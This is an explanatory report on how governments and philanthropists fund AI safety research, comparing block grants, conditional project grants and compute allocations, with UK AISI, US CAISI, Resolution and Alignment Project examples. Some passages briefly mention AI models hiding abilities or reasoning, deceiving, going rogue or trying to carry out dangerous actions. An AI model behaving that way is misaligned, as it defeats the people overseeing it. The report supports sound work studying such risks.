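# Public Funding for AI Safety Research: Block Funds, Conditional Grants, Computing Time and the Staff to Assess Them

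## How public money and computing time reach AI safety researchers

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers measure the risks, for example by testing whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Others develop remedies: safeguards, which stop a model from helping with dangerous requests; alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its makers and users intend; and control, which limits the damage a model can do if alignment fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), does both kinds of work and has over 100 technical staff. AI companies, universities and non-profit organisations do most of the rest.

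### Why governments pay for it

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A published method for detecting when a model is hiding its abilities is a public good, because every developer can use it, including those who paid nothing towards it. A firm that funds such work pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so firms will fund less of it than would be worthwhile for society as a whole. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow made this argument about research in general around 1960, and it remains the standard case for state funding of science.

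The argument that companies underinvest in research applies to some AI safety research better than to the rest. AI companies have commercial reasons to stop their products from harming customers, and they publish some of what they learn. Underinvestment should be greatest where a result helps competitors as much as the firm that paid for it, or where the research is likely to find that the firm's own product is unsafe. Public funders are therefore concerned with additionality, meaning the research that would not have happened without their funding. Governments also want the knowledge for themselves. AISI's stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

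There is also a practical argument that a university group studying a large model needs many processors at once, access to the model, and engineers who could earn more at AI companies. AISI advertises its computing resources and priority access to top models when it recruits, which suggests that researchers elsewhere lack them.

Ministers often also claim that public research spending brings returns. DSIT (2025), in its research and development plans to 2029/30, estimates that each pound of public research money draws in £2 of private research spending on average and produces £8 of net benefits in the long run. These estimates cover all publicly funded research, so they are weak evidence about the returns on AI safety research.

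### The basic instruments

With block funding, a government gives an institution money for a period, and the institution divides it among projects. A conditional project grant funds one described project, and the funder pays only if the recipient meets agreed terms such as milestones and reports. Funders usually award these grants through a competitive call, in which they invite applications and then rank or select among them. A compute allocation is a grant of computing time on a shared machine, usually without cash. Funders count it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics processor, the type of chip on which most AI models run.

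The example below follows an imaginary £1 million to show the differences. Its sums and timings are invented except where a source is named, but the procedures are typical.

**Block funding.** The government gives the million to a university for one year. It sets the amount using a formula based on the quality of the university's past research, so no official reads a proposal. The university receives the money in instalments, and its committees decide whether to spend it on a post in machine learning, a shared server or something unrelated to AI safety. At the end of the year the university accounts for the total but does not have to show that any one project succeeded. The government learns how good the work was only when it next assesses the university, which may be years later.

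Block grants are a large part of how the UK pays for university research. DSIT's memorandum explaining its 2026/27 spending request to Parliament lists £2,258 million for quality-related funding, the main UK block grant for university research, and £815 million for research projects that applicants propose (DSIT, 2026). Both figures come from the budget for curiosity-driven research at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. UKRI also pays for projects under other headings, so block grants make up a smaller share of the total than these two figures suggest.

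To award conditional project grants, the government might open a call for projects of up to £200,000 each, the ceiling in AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Sixty teams send a short expression of interest, and officials invite fifteen of them to write a full application. Outside reviewers score the fifteen, a panel chooses five, and each winner's university signs an agreement that lists milestones. All this takes six months. The projects run for two years, and the funder pays quarterly in arrears, so each university covers the first three months of salaries itself and then claims £25,000, nine months after the call opened. The university sends a progress report with every claim, and the funder can withhold payment if the team misses a milestone.

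In a **compute allocation**, the government spends the £1 million on running a public supercomputer and gives away time on it. If a GPU-hour costs £2, the money provides 500,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about 57 GPUs day and night for a year. An applicant says how many hours the project needs and shows that its software will run on the machine. Technical staff check the request, and a panel or the operator decides. Access lasts for a fixed period, and unused hours usually lapse. Most of the reporting comes from the machine's logs, with a short account of results at the end. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) and the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) both give out computing time. The allocation doesn't cover salaries, so a team with 50,000 GPU-hours but nobody to write the code can do very little with them.

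The government could also spend the £1 million at its own institute. At £150,000 per researcher, including overheads (shared costs such as rent, administration and IT), the money would employ six or seven researchers for a year, and managers could move them to a new problem within days.

| Instrument | Who chooses the project | What the researchers get | Usual conditions | Staff the funder needs |
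|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block funding | The institution | Cash for a period | Annual accounts; a review of the institution every few years | Few, apart from the periodic review |
| Conditional project grant | The funder, on reviewers' advice | Cash for one project, often in arrears | Milestones, progress reports, limits on spending | Call managers, expert reviewers, someone to follow each project |
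| Programme led by a director | One specialist with a budget | Cash under contract | Targets that the director can change; early stopping | A few senior specialists with time for every team |
| Compute allocation | The machine's operator or a panel | GPU-hours | An end date; a report on use and results | Technical assessors and user support |
| Cloud or model credits | The company, or a public body working with it | Prepaid use of the company's computers or AI models | The company's terms of service; often an expiry date | Few, though someone must judge whether the service suits the work |
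| Research in a government institute | The institute's managers | Salaries, equipment, access to models | Government rules and priorities | The researchers themselves |

The right-hand column is mostly about evaluation capacity, the qualified people and time a funder has to judge proposals, follow projects and check results. Model testing, in which an institute examines an AI system, is separate work but draws on the same small group of specialists. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that government finds it especially hard to recruit testing and evaluation experts because they can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He suggested hiring them for limited "tours of duty". A grant programme that needs expert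 reviewers has the same difficulty, and it will be worse if the best reviewers also want to apply for grants.

### What the UK spends

In April 2025, DSIT (2025) allocated £66 million to AISI for the financial year 2025/26. AISI's £240 million comes from the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead. It was part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT then divided the £240 million into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, and its annual report of July 2026 places the sum in the same four years (DSIT, 2026). Press reports have described this funding in a way that invites double counting. Mint, for example, reported that AISI got £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, although none of the £240 million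 was for spending before April 2026.

Under that plan, AISI faced a cut. According to DSIT's memorandum, the £60 million for 2026/27 was £9 million, or 13%, less than the previous year's final budget, which implies that that budget had grown from an original £66 million to £69 million. DSIT had described the four-year figure as enough to maintain current operations, though inflation reduces the value of a flat sum each year. The £60 million is also only about 0.4% of the £14.1 billion that the department plans to spend on research in 2026/27.

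On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government published the Budget's AI measures, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an additional £120 million for AISI's testing and research but doesn't give a period for the spending. If AISI spreads the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. The government has not yet published yearly figures, so this is only one possible reading.

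The whole package is a little over £600 million, and most of it is for things other than AI safety research. The largest item is £165 million for protection against biological threats, which includes an AI Biosecurity Lab. Cyber defence gets £130 million, with £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Sovereign AI programme, which backs British AI companies, gets £60 million to invest and another £60 million to buy research, some of it on AI security and assurance. Smaller amounts go to local partnerships (£30 million), the AI Economics Institute (£23 million over three years), a chip-design academy (£18 million), a challenge prize (£15 million) and research on how AI will change jobs (£10 million a year).

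Budget-day figures differ somewhat between accounts. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) gives £154 million for cyber defences and £140 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, and adds £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Both accounts give £120 million for AISI.

The amount AISI passes on in grants matters more to outside researchers than its total budget, but the budget tables give AISI a single line with no separate figure for grants. The £5 million Challenge Fund gives a partial indication. At £200,000 a project, it pays for 25 awards, or more if some are smaller. If AISI paid out the whole fund in one year, it would amount to about 8% of a £60 million budget. AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a larger grant fund to which other governments and companies contribute, so some of the money in those awards does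 not come from AISI. Neither the £240 million nor the new £120 million is a measure of how much money outside researchers can apply for.

### What the US spends

AISI's nearest US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. CAISI received $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 through fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, FedScoop reported.

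The $10 million for CAISI was an upper limit. Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the spending bill, under which NIST was to devote at least $55 million to AI research and measurement, with "up to $10,000,000" of it for CAISI. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* gave the same two figures in January 2026. Members of the House repeated them that April in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), where they asked for full funding in the following year.

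Congress may provide more money. H.R. 9363, a bill to establish CAISI in law, would authorise $20 million a year, and the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, believes CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it, arguing that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would require. Even if the bill passes, a separate appropriations act must supply the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had the fiscal 2027 act in draft on 12 November 2026.

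Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's in July 2026, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. The funding ratio looks low, since AISI's £60 million is worth more than six times CAISI's $10 million. Neither budget shows how much university researchers receive. In the US, most federal money for academic computer science comes from the National Science Foundation, whose budget Congress proposed to cut by nearly 4% for fiscal 2026 after the administration had asked for a cut of about 57%, according to MeriTalk.

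### Where supporters of each method disagree

Supporters of block funding think that institutions close to the research choose projects better than a distant panel does, while supporters of conditional grants want money approved for a safety problem to be spent on that problem. Their disagreement stems from a factual dispute over whether reviewers can identify the best proposals, and whether the selection process justifies the applicants' time and expert staff it requires. Funders must also choose between many small awards and a few large ones, and decide whether to share public computers widely or reserve part of them for AI safety. People also disagree about how much grant conditions, and companies that share the cost, change what researchers study.

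## The case for block funding without project conditions

A research group with block funding doesn't have to win approval for each project, so it can change direction quickly. Supporters of block funding for AI safety usually cite this advantage first because AI changes so fast.

Suppose a team wins a two-year project grant to detect when a particular type of model hides its reasoning. Eight months later, AI companies adopt a new design and the method stops working. The team can carry on towards milestones that no longer matter, or it can ask the funder to change them and wait while officials consult reviewers. With block funding, the team would need only its director's permission to change course and could be testing the new design within a week.

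Block funding also makes it easier to employ people for longer. A university with two years of project money will usually offer a two-year contract, which is unattractive to an engineer who could get a permanent, better-paid job at an AI company. If the university expects its grant to recur, it can risk offering a permanent post, because it can move the person to other work when a project ends. It can also pay for staff no single project needs full-time, such as an engineer who maintains software that six projects share.

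Some alignment research may take years to produce anything. A mathematician trying to prove that a training method is safe can't honestly promise a result by month nine. Funders who ask for such promises will tend to get applications for work with predictable results. An institution with block funding can let the mathematician try for three years and judge her on the quality of her work, even if she proves nothing.

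Block grants also spare researchers most of the effort of writing applications. In the imaginary call described earlier, 55 of the 60 teams made that effort and received no funding. Universities still have to prepare for the periodic assessment of their work, however.

These benefits reach AI safety only if the institution wants to work on it. Universities have many other uses for the money, and the way the UK shares out its main block grant gives them no particular reason to choose AI safety.

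### How the UK calculates its main block grant

Research England, the part of UKRI that funds universities in England, has budgeted £2,024 million for quality-related research (QR) funding in the academic year 2026/27 (Research England, 2026). DSIT's memorandum gives a larger figure of £2,258 million, but it counts by financial year and may group the grants differently. "Mainstream" QR makes up £1,327 million of Research England's total. The rest supports the supervision of research students (£350 million), research funded by charities (£223 million), research with businesses (£116 million) and research libraries (£7 million).

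Mainstream QR depends on the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national exercise that last took place in 2021. Expert panels graded each university's work in each subject, with four stars as the top grade. They graded three things separately: outputs, which are mostly publications; impact outside academia; and the research environment, meaning how well the university supports its researchers. UKRI's *Mainstream quality-related research (QR) funding technical guide* explains how Research England turns the grades into money:

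1. Research England divides the budget among four broad groups of subjects, in the same proportions as after the previous REF in 2014. It splits each group's money into three pots, with 60% for outputs, 25% for impact and 15% for environment.
2. For each pot, it gives every department a quality score, which is four times the share of work with four stars plus the share with three stars. Work with a lower grade adds nothing.
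3. It multiplies the quality score by the volume of research, which is the number of full-time-equivalent staff with significant responsibility for research.
4. It multiplies the result by a subject cost weight: 1.6 for laboratory and clinical subjects, 1.3 for subjects with intermediate costs and 1.0 for the others. Universities in inner London get a further weight of 1.12, and those in outer London get 1.08.
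5. It shares each pot among universities in proportion to their results from step 4, and then adjusts the sums where universities made a joint submission.

The example below is an imaginary computer science department outside London, with 50 researchers and a cost weight of 1.3. The weights in the table are current, but the department's grades and the national totals are invented. The table assumes the department's group of subjects has £300 million to share.

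| | Outputs | Impact | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work with four stars | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Share of work with three stars | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Quality score | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Weighted volume (score × 50 × 1.3) | 136.5 | 156 | 182 |
| National pot | £180 million | £75 million | £45 million |
| Weighted volume of all universities | 45,000 | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| Value of one unit | £4,000 | £1,500 | £1,000 |
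| Department's share | £546,000 | £234,000 | £182,000 |

The department earns its university £962,000 a year, or about £19,000 per researcher. The same department in inner London would earn about £1.08 million. The university doesn't have to divide the money among departments in the proportions they earned it.

Now suppose that five of the 50 researchers switch from computer graphics to studying how to control AI agents. None of the numbers in the table changes, so the grant stays at £962,000. If the department instead hires five extra people for this work, the grant still doesn't change until after the next REF, because Research England uses the staff numbers from 2021. After that, if the new researchers' work earns the same grades, the grant rises by £96,200, just as it would for five more graphics researchers.

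Better research does bring in more money. If a tenth of the department's outputs rose from three stars to four, the university would gain £78,000 a year, whatever the outputs were about. An AI safety team could improve the impact score if a government adopted its tests, but so could a team whose video compression method became an industry standard. The cost weight doesn't reflect a subject's importance to society either. A philosopher studying AI risk, whose subject has a weight of 1.0, brings in less than an equally good computer scientist, whose subject has a weight of 1.3.

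Step 1 also limits how much the grant can grow with a field, because Research England holds each group's share constant. If every computer science department hired AI safety researchers, the group would receive no more money, and each unit of weighted volume would be worth less.

All this makes QR an expensive way to buy AI safety research. If AI safety is 1% of a university's research, and the university spends new money as it spends the old, the government must add £100 million to the block grant to get £1 million more AI safety research. Supporters would answer that QR is meant to complement project grants, as part of what Research England calls a "dual support system". QR helps to pay for the professors and permanent departments without which nobody could apply for an AI safety grant. That is a good reason to keep QR, but it doesn't help a minister who wants more AI safety research within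 two years.

QR is more convincing as a source of stability. Research England raised the budget for each part of QR by 1.88% for 2026/27 and kept the weights the same. Kernohan, in *Research England funding allocations, 2026-27*, describes stability as a principal aim of Research England's funding when universities are short of money and need to plan ahead. But Research England also warns that it could revise announced allocations if government funding changes, and it is reviewing this kind of funding until 2030. A university that relies on QR to create a permanent post is therefore taking some risk.

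Critics of block funding complain most often about weak accountability. Research England is itself trying to learn more about how universities use the money. It piloted a "transparency programme" in 2025/26, and the results will affect how it extends the programme. The need for such a programme suggests that ministers can't easily find out how much QR reaches AI safety. Supporters reply that the REF holds universities to account for results, whereas project reviewers can judge only plans. A university whose research gets worse will lose money for years, but the penalty is slow to arrive. Grants for 2026/27 still depend on work that universities submitted before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the panels graded that work on its quality, not on whether it made AI safer.

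A funder can also restrict what a university buys without choosing its projects. Research England's separate capital grants, worth £174 million in 2026/27, must go towards sustaining existing facilities, and universities must spend them by 31 March 2027. The grants cannot pay for major new infrastructure, which presumably rules out a large new computing cluster for AI safety.

Formula funding also favours universities that are already strong. The 24 universities in the Russell Group, an association of large research universities, receive £814.4 million of mainstream QR, about 64% of the total, and all other universities receive £450.9 million. These figures, from Times Higher Education's *‘Beware trade-offs’ of removing REF funding for 3\* outputs*, are based on an earlier year's budget of £1.26 billion. If Research England stopped paying for three-star work, the group's funding would rise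 to £864.6 million.

Defenders of the formula can say that large universities with good grades ought to get more, and that the calculation doesn't depend on a university's name or age. This is a fair answer to a smaller university, but it doesn't help researchers whose institutions aren't eligible. Only institutions that took part in the 2021 REF can receive mainstream QR, and Research England gave no formula funding to new providers for 2026/27. An AI safety non-profit that opened in 2024 can't receive any of this money, however good its work.

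### Block grants to a dedicated institute

A government can direct block funding to one field without attaching project conditions by giving the money to an institute that works only in that field. The UK is planning such an institute for biological threats. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of government funding and a scientific advisory committee. It is meant to have enough autonomy to "move with the speed and focus of a frontier AI–bio company". Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google* (the title should say pounds), sees the lab as part of a wider strategy of creating AI institutions outside existing departments.

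Under a block grant, ministers choose the field and the recipient, and the lab's managers decide everything else. They could close a disappointing project and give its staff and laboratory space to another the next month without asking officials to amend an agreement.

Companies have promised up to £200 million more, but the lab can't spend most of it freely. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Since credits can't be used for salaries, the lab will have to pay its scientists from the public money and whatever philanthropists add.

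It is too early to call the £100 million unconditional, because the announcement does not give the spending period, payment rules or grant terms. If the final agreement requires ministers to approve each programme of work, the lab will have less freedom than a university has with QR funding.

When a government gives up project conditions, the mission statement becomes its main means of control, and a broad mission lets managers move away from the problem that ministers had in mind. The lab, for example, will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. This would protect people against diseases from any source, including ones designed with the help of AI, but the lab might do little research on how to stop an AI model from giving that help.

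A single large grant also needs a trustworthy recipient, because one bad choice can waste the whole sum. Supporters of block funding would usually back people with a good record, commission an outside review every few years, and end the grant if the institute does badly. A new institute has no record, so the funder must judge its founders. The funder can also hold back part of the money as a safeguard.

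Resolution, a new alignment research non-profit formerly called Sequent, has a grant with this structure. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, awarded it $160 million in 2026. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million as a "base" and says that the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) calls the award the funder's largest ever AI safety grant. Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution, and some of its researchers came from AISI's alignment team, so Coefficient Giving could judge the people even though the organisation was new.

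The base, about two-thirds of the total, works like block funding. With $108 million, Resolution can offer long contracts and start research that may fail. It expects some of this research to fail, and in its launch announcement it described the research as a set of bets "all of which could fail". A milestone such as "complete the proof by June" would be of little use for such work, because a missed deadline could mean either that the team was slow or that the theorem was false.

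The $52 million works more like a conditional grant, but the conditions concern the organisation's ability to use the money. Suppose Resolution plans to employ 60 researchers and finds only 35 who are good enough. It will spend less on salaries and probably need less computing time, so Coefficient Giving can keep some of the money for something else. The funder has to count staff and examine computing plans to decide how much, which is much easier than judging whether a line of mathematics is promising.

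The arrangement has a weakness, since an organisation that gets more money when it hires more people has a reason to lower its hiring standards. Resolution's announcement does not define "hiring success", so it is unclear whether the quality of the recruits counts. The base funding also includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, and for that money Coefficient Giving has let Resolution choose the recipients as well as the projects.

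UKRI has split its funding for two new AI research laboratories differently. It planned to give each about £8 million at first and to release more after an assessment in autumn 2026, once it had seen early progress and robust plans. This gives the government more control over the research than a condition about hiring would, but it requires assessors who can tell whether the progress is real, and it leaves laboratories unsure of their later budgets while they are trying to recruit.

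A government would find it hard to copy other parts of the Resolution grant. Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. A private donor can choose an organisation because it trusts the founder, but a department has to show Parliament and the organisations it turned down that it chose fairly.

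It is also harder to show that unconditional money pays for research that would not have happened otherwise. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. If a government gave a block grant to an organisation that private donors were ready to support, those donors could give their money elsewhere, and the organisation would do no more research than before. A public block grant should achieve most where private donors are absent, or where the recipient needs things that only a government can provide, such as secret information about biological threats.

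### Evidence from other sciences

The best-known evidence for flexible funding comes from US life scientists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. HHMI is a private organisation that supports people rather than projects and tolerates early failure. According to MIT News, NIH grants lasted three to five years, had more specific aims and ended immediately if the NIH did not renew them.

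The study followed 73 scientists up to 2006. HHMI had appointed them between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with two other groups, 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and 92 with MERIT awards, which the NIH gives to highly promising projects. Azoulay and his co-authors gave more weight to comparison scientists whose earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI group, and measured how each group's output changed over time. They counted papers among the top 5% and top 1% most cited in their fields, and looked for new keywords as a sign that a scientist had changed subject.

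HHMI scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similar NIH-funded scientists, and their papers' keywords suggested that they had moved into new areas. This supports the argument about freedom and time, but the weighting could only correct for differences that appeared in the records. HHMI's selectors may have seen promise that publication counts didn't show, and the prestige of an HHMI appointment may itself attract citations. HHMI also chose its scientists in a demanding competition, so the study is better evidence for giving proven people long, flexible support than for paying whole universities by formula. Resolution's grant is closer to the HHMI model than QR is.

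Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, compared block and competitive funding more directly. They combined a large survey of research projects in Japan, where both kinds of funding are important, with data on the resulting papers. On average, projects with competitive funding produced more novel papers than projects with internal block funding. This contradicts the concern that competitive funding favours safe and conventional projects, which was one of their reasons for doing the study.

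Wang and colleagues found that the average advantage of competitive funding in novelty held only for researchers with high status, such as senior and male scientists. Among junior and female researchers, competitively funded work was less novel than block-funded work. They suggest that selection procedures are less open to new ideas from people with low status, who then stop proposing them. Because nobody assigned projects to the two types of funding at random, other explanations are possible. Senior researchers might, for example, save their most original ideas for large competitive grants and use block funding for routine work.

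In a 2018 study, Ulf Sandström and Peter van den Besselaar compared countries by how much their output of highly cited papers grew for each percentage increase in research funding. This method avoids some of the difficulty of comparing budgets across countries. More competition for funds did not explain why some countries did better. The efficient systems tended to combine high institutional funding with good evaluation of finished research, while less efficient ones relied on strong control beforehand by project funders or university managers. This is weak evidence of cause, because the countries are few and differ in many other ways, but it suggests that block funding works best when somebody checks the results.

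None of these studies covers AI safety, and some of their findings probably apply to it better than others. The ability to change direction should matter at least as much in AI as in biology, since a new model can make a method obsolete within months. The benefit of long, patient support is less certain. Such support suits alignment theory, but much of the work on testing models and building safeguards takes weeks or months, and the results may not stay useful for long. HHMI's scientists had at least 11 years to prove themselves, which is longer than most AI safety funders think they can wait.

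Citations and novelty are also poor measures of what a government wants from this research. A careful test that confirms an existing safeguard works may be very valuable to the public but earn few citations. A university can use block funding to pay for such work, but if it wants good REF grades, it has a reason to prefer research that impresses other academics.

The Japanese result may be the most relevant to AI safety because the field is young and many of its researchers have not had time to build a reputation. If selection panels in AI safety also undervalue unfamiliar applicants, competitive calls will miss some good ideas. Block funding helps only if the people who allocate it within the institution judge junior colleagues better than panels do, and professors dividing a departmental budget may share the panels' prejudices.

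## The case for competitive project grants with conditions

A competitive call lets a government pay for work on one problem without first deciding which institution should do it. Only a small part of a larger block grant to universities would reach AI safety. With a call, ministers can spend most of the money on the subject they name, though some winners might have done the work anyway with other money.

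Supporters also like that open calls reach people the funder has never heard of. Unlike Research England's formula, a call can fund an economist at a foreign university or a non-profit that started last year, provided they hear about it in time and write a convincing proposal.

Published criteria make the funder's choices easier to defend. Applicants know the criteria beforehand, and officials who turn down a famous professor can point to the one that the proposal failed to meet. The director of an institute with a block grant may choose just as well, but only has to compare a colleague's project with others at the institute.

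Conditions also let the state stop paying for work that has failed. Suppose a university wins £240,000 for a twelve-month project, and the funder pays £20,000 after each month's work. In the fourth month the team discovers that its method cannot work. If the project stops at the end of that month, the funder has spent £80,000 and can offer the other £160,000 to someone else. An institute with block funding could also drop the project, but it would keep the unspent money.

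The funder saves this money only if somebody notices the failure. A team whose salaries depend on the next payment has little reason to say that its method is hopeless, and an official who checks only that a report has arrived won't find out. The funder needs a specialist who understands the research, which is one reason AISI assigns a "research sponsor" to each project.

### How the Alignment Project chose its projects

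AISI's Alignment Project, which opened on 30 July 2025, is the largest of the institute's grant schemes. It began with about £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that most grants would be between £50,000 and £1 million, and that the coalition might consider larger ones. The call asked for research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to (roughly, control) and how to design systems that don't try (roughly, alignment).

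AISI planned to reach decisions within 16 weeks of the launch:

| Date in 2025 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The call opens |
| 10 September | Deadline for expressions of interest |
| 17 September | AISI tells applicants whether they are on the shortlist |
| 15 October | Deadline for full applications |
| 5 to 19 November | AISI tells applicants the final decision |
| Within two weeks of signing the agreement | The project starts |

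Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply. AISI checked that each organisation was legally registered and financially sound, and looked for signs of fraud. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) added that the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant. Most PhD students therefore couldn't lead a project, though they could work on one. Researchers without an employer could apply, and AISI would usually pair them with an organisation that could receive the money.

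Only some of the coalition's funders would consider companies, which might be offered investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant. UK subsidy rules could also exclude a business that had received more than £315,000 of certain small subsidies over three financial years.

**Expression of interest.** In this short first application, a team had up to 500 words to describe the problem and its solution, 500 for the expected results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. It also listed up to five pieces of earlier work. Applicants didn't need their university's formal approval at this stage, which made it easier to try an idea. AISI's research sponsors then judged the eligible proposals on five criteria:

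- **Relevance:** the project addresses a well-defined problem within the aims of the call.
- **Feasibility:** the objectives and methods are clear, and the team can achieve them with the time and money requested.
- **Innovation:** the work goes beyond small improvements to existing research.
- **Actionability:** the project will produce tangible results, and the team has a plan for getting them to people who can use them.
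- **Capacity:** the team has the skills and record to do the work, and its budget is reasonable.

An applicant had to pass all five criteria, which is stricter than adding up the scores. For example, if reviewers marked each criterion out of five and three was a pass, a proposal with four fives and a two for feasibility would average 4.4 but fail, while one with five threes would average 3.0 and pass. The rule protects the funder from brilliant plans that nobody can carry out, but it may also exclude an original idea from someone with little track record. When applicants asked which criterion mattered most, AISI replied that it would judge expressions of interest "holistically", so reviewers may have applied the rule with some flexibility.

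Actionability need not rule out theoretical work, such as the mathematician's three-year attempt at a proof. AISI had no preference between theory and experiments, or between immediate and long-term benefits, and it accepted research papers as results. A mathematician could promise a paper on the attempt without promising that the proof would succeed. But the scheme's projects were supposed to last two years at most, so three years of work would be hard to fit.

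At the full application stage, AISI assigned each shortlisted team a research sponsor who knew its subject. Over three or four weeks, the sponsor commented on the methods and risks, helped match the budget to the work, and checked the proposal before submission. This help matters most to applicants from other fields, who may have a good idea but not know what alignment researchers have already tried. AISI gave no individual feedback to the teams it rejected at the first stage.

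**Final decision.** A panel without the sponsors assessed the full applications and made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions. AISI excluded the sponsors to avoid "advocacy bias", since anyone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to win. The sponsors still had considerable influence because they had reviewed the expressions of interest. Each funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria, so a project could pass AISI's five tests and still fail to satisfy its intended funder.

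### What winners had to agree to

Winners signed a funding agreement that set out the milestones, reports and payments. The guidance says they had two weeks to sign it, but AISI's *How to apply* says one. Projects funded by AISI or DSIT used a standard, non-negotiable agreement. Other members of the coalition could set different terms, so teams in the same round may have worked under different rules.

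The host organisation paid the project's costs first and claimed the money back each month, after reporting on its milestones. In exceptional cases AISI would consider one advance payment. AISI scaled the reporting to the project's size and length, but a typical team would have a monthly call with its sponsor and report on agreed financial and other measures. At the end the team submitted a final report, which AISI checked against the agreed outcomes.

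Alignment Project grants covered 100% of eligible costs, including project staff salaries, minor equipment, software, data, computing and travel. UKRI normally pays 80% of the full cost of a university research project, and the university has to find the rest. Teams could not spend Alignment Project money on lobbying, training or equipment that they would mainly use after the project ended. AISI excluded training because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. The scheme could therefore bring in established researchers from other fields, but it did much less to help beginners learn the work.

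AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* let the host claim nothing for overheads, claim 20% of its labour costs, or, as the clarification document explains, submit its own calculation. A project with £150,000 of labour costs would get £30,000 under the second method. Only the host's overheads counted, so if a university led a project and a small charity did half the work, the charity couldn't claim a share of its own rent as an overhead.

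The recipient owned any intellectual property it created with the grant, but gave the Alignment Project a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use it. The licence was non-exclusive, so the recipient could sell the same work to others. It was also sub-licensable, so the Alignment Project could let third parties use the work. If a team invented a good way to detect deception in AI models, AISI could use the method in its own model testing and might allow another government to do the same. This makes the research more of a public good than if a company had paid for it and kept it secret.

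If a team couldn't finish, AISI would hold a formal review. The funder could then end the grant, or ask for part of the money back if the team had no valid reason. The agreement also ended if the applicant moved to another university, because it was between the funder and the original university, not the researcher. This rule is harsh on the rest of the team, since a postdoctoral researcher could lose her funding halfway through a successful project because her professor took a job elsewhere. It also gives professors a reason to stay, which a university may welcome.

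### The first round

According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

| Stage | Applications | Success rate at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | Over 800 | About 13% reached the shortlist |
| Full application | 101 | About 59% won funding |
| Whole process | Over 800 | About 7.5% won funding |

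Because there were more than 800 applications, the first and last percentages are slightly too high. AISI did most of its rejecting early. About 700 teams were rejected after writing a proposal of roughly 1,200 words, and only 41 were rejected after writing a full application. Asking everyone for a full proposal would have wasted far more of the applicants' time. But AISI had allowed only a week to sort the first 800, so it made most of its rejections using short proposals that it probably read more quickly than the full applications.

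Judging by the number of applications, many more researchers are willing to work on alignment than the scheme could support. We can't tell from that number how many of them had good ideas, since AISI had invited people who were only beginning to explore the subject. The 41 teams that failed at the second stage are better evidence of unmet demand because specialists had already judged their ideas worth developing. But AISI did not explain in its announcement whether the panel found faults in those proposals or the money ran out.

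The call attracted some researchers from outside AI, but some of the winners were already well known. Their fields include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are among the best-known economists in their field, are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. The third project that AISI described in detail belongs to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most famous AI researchers in the world.

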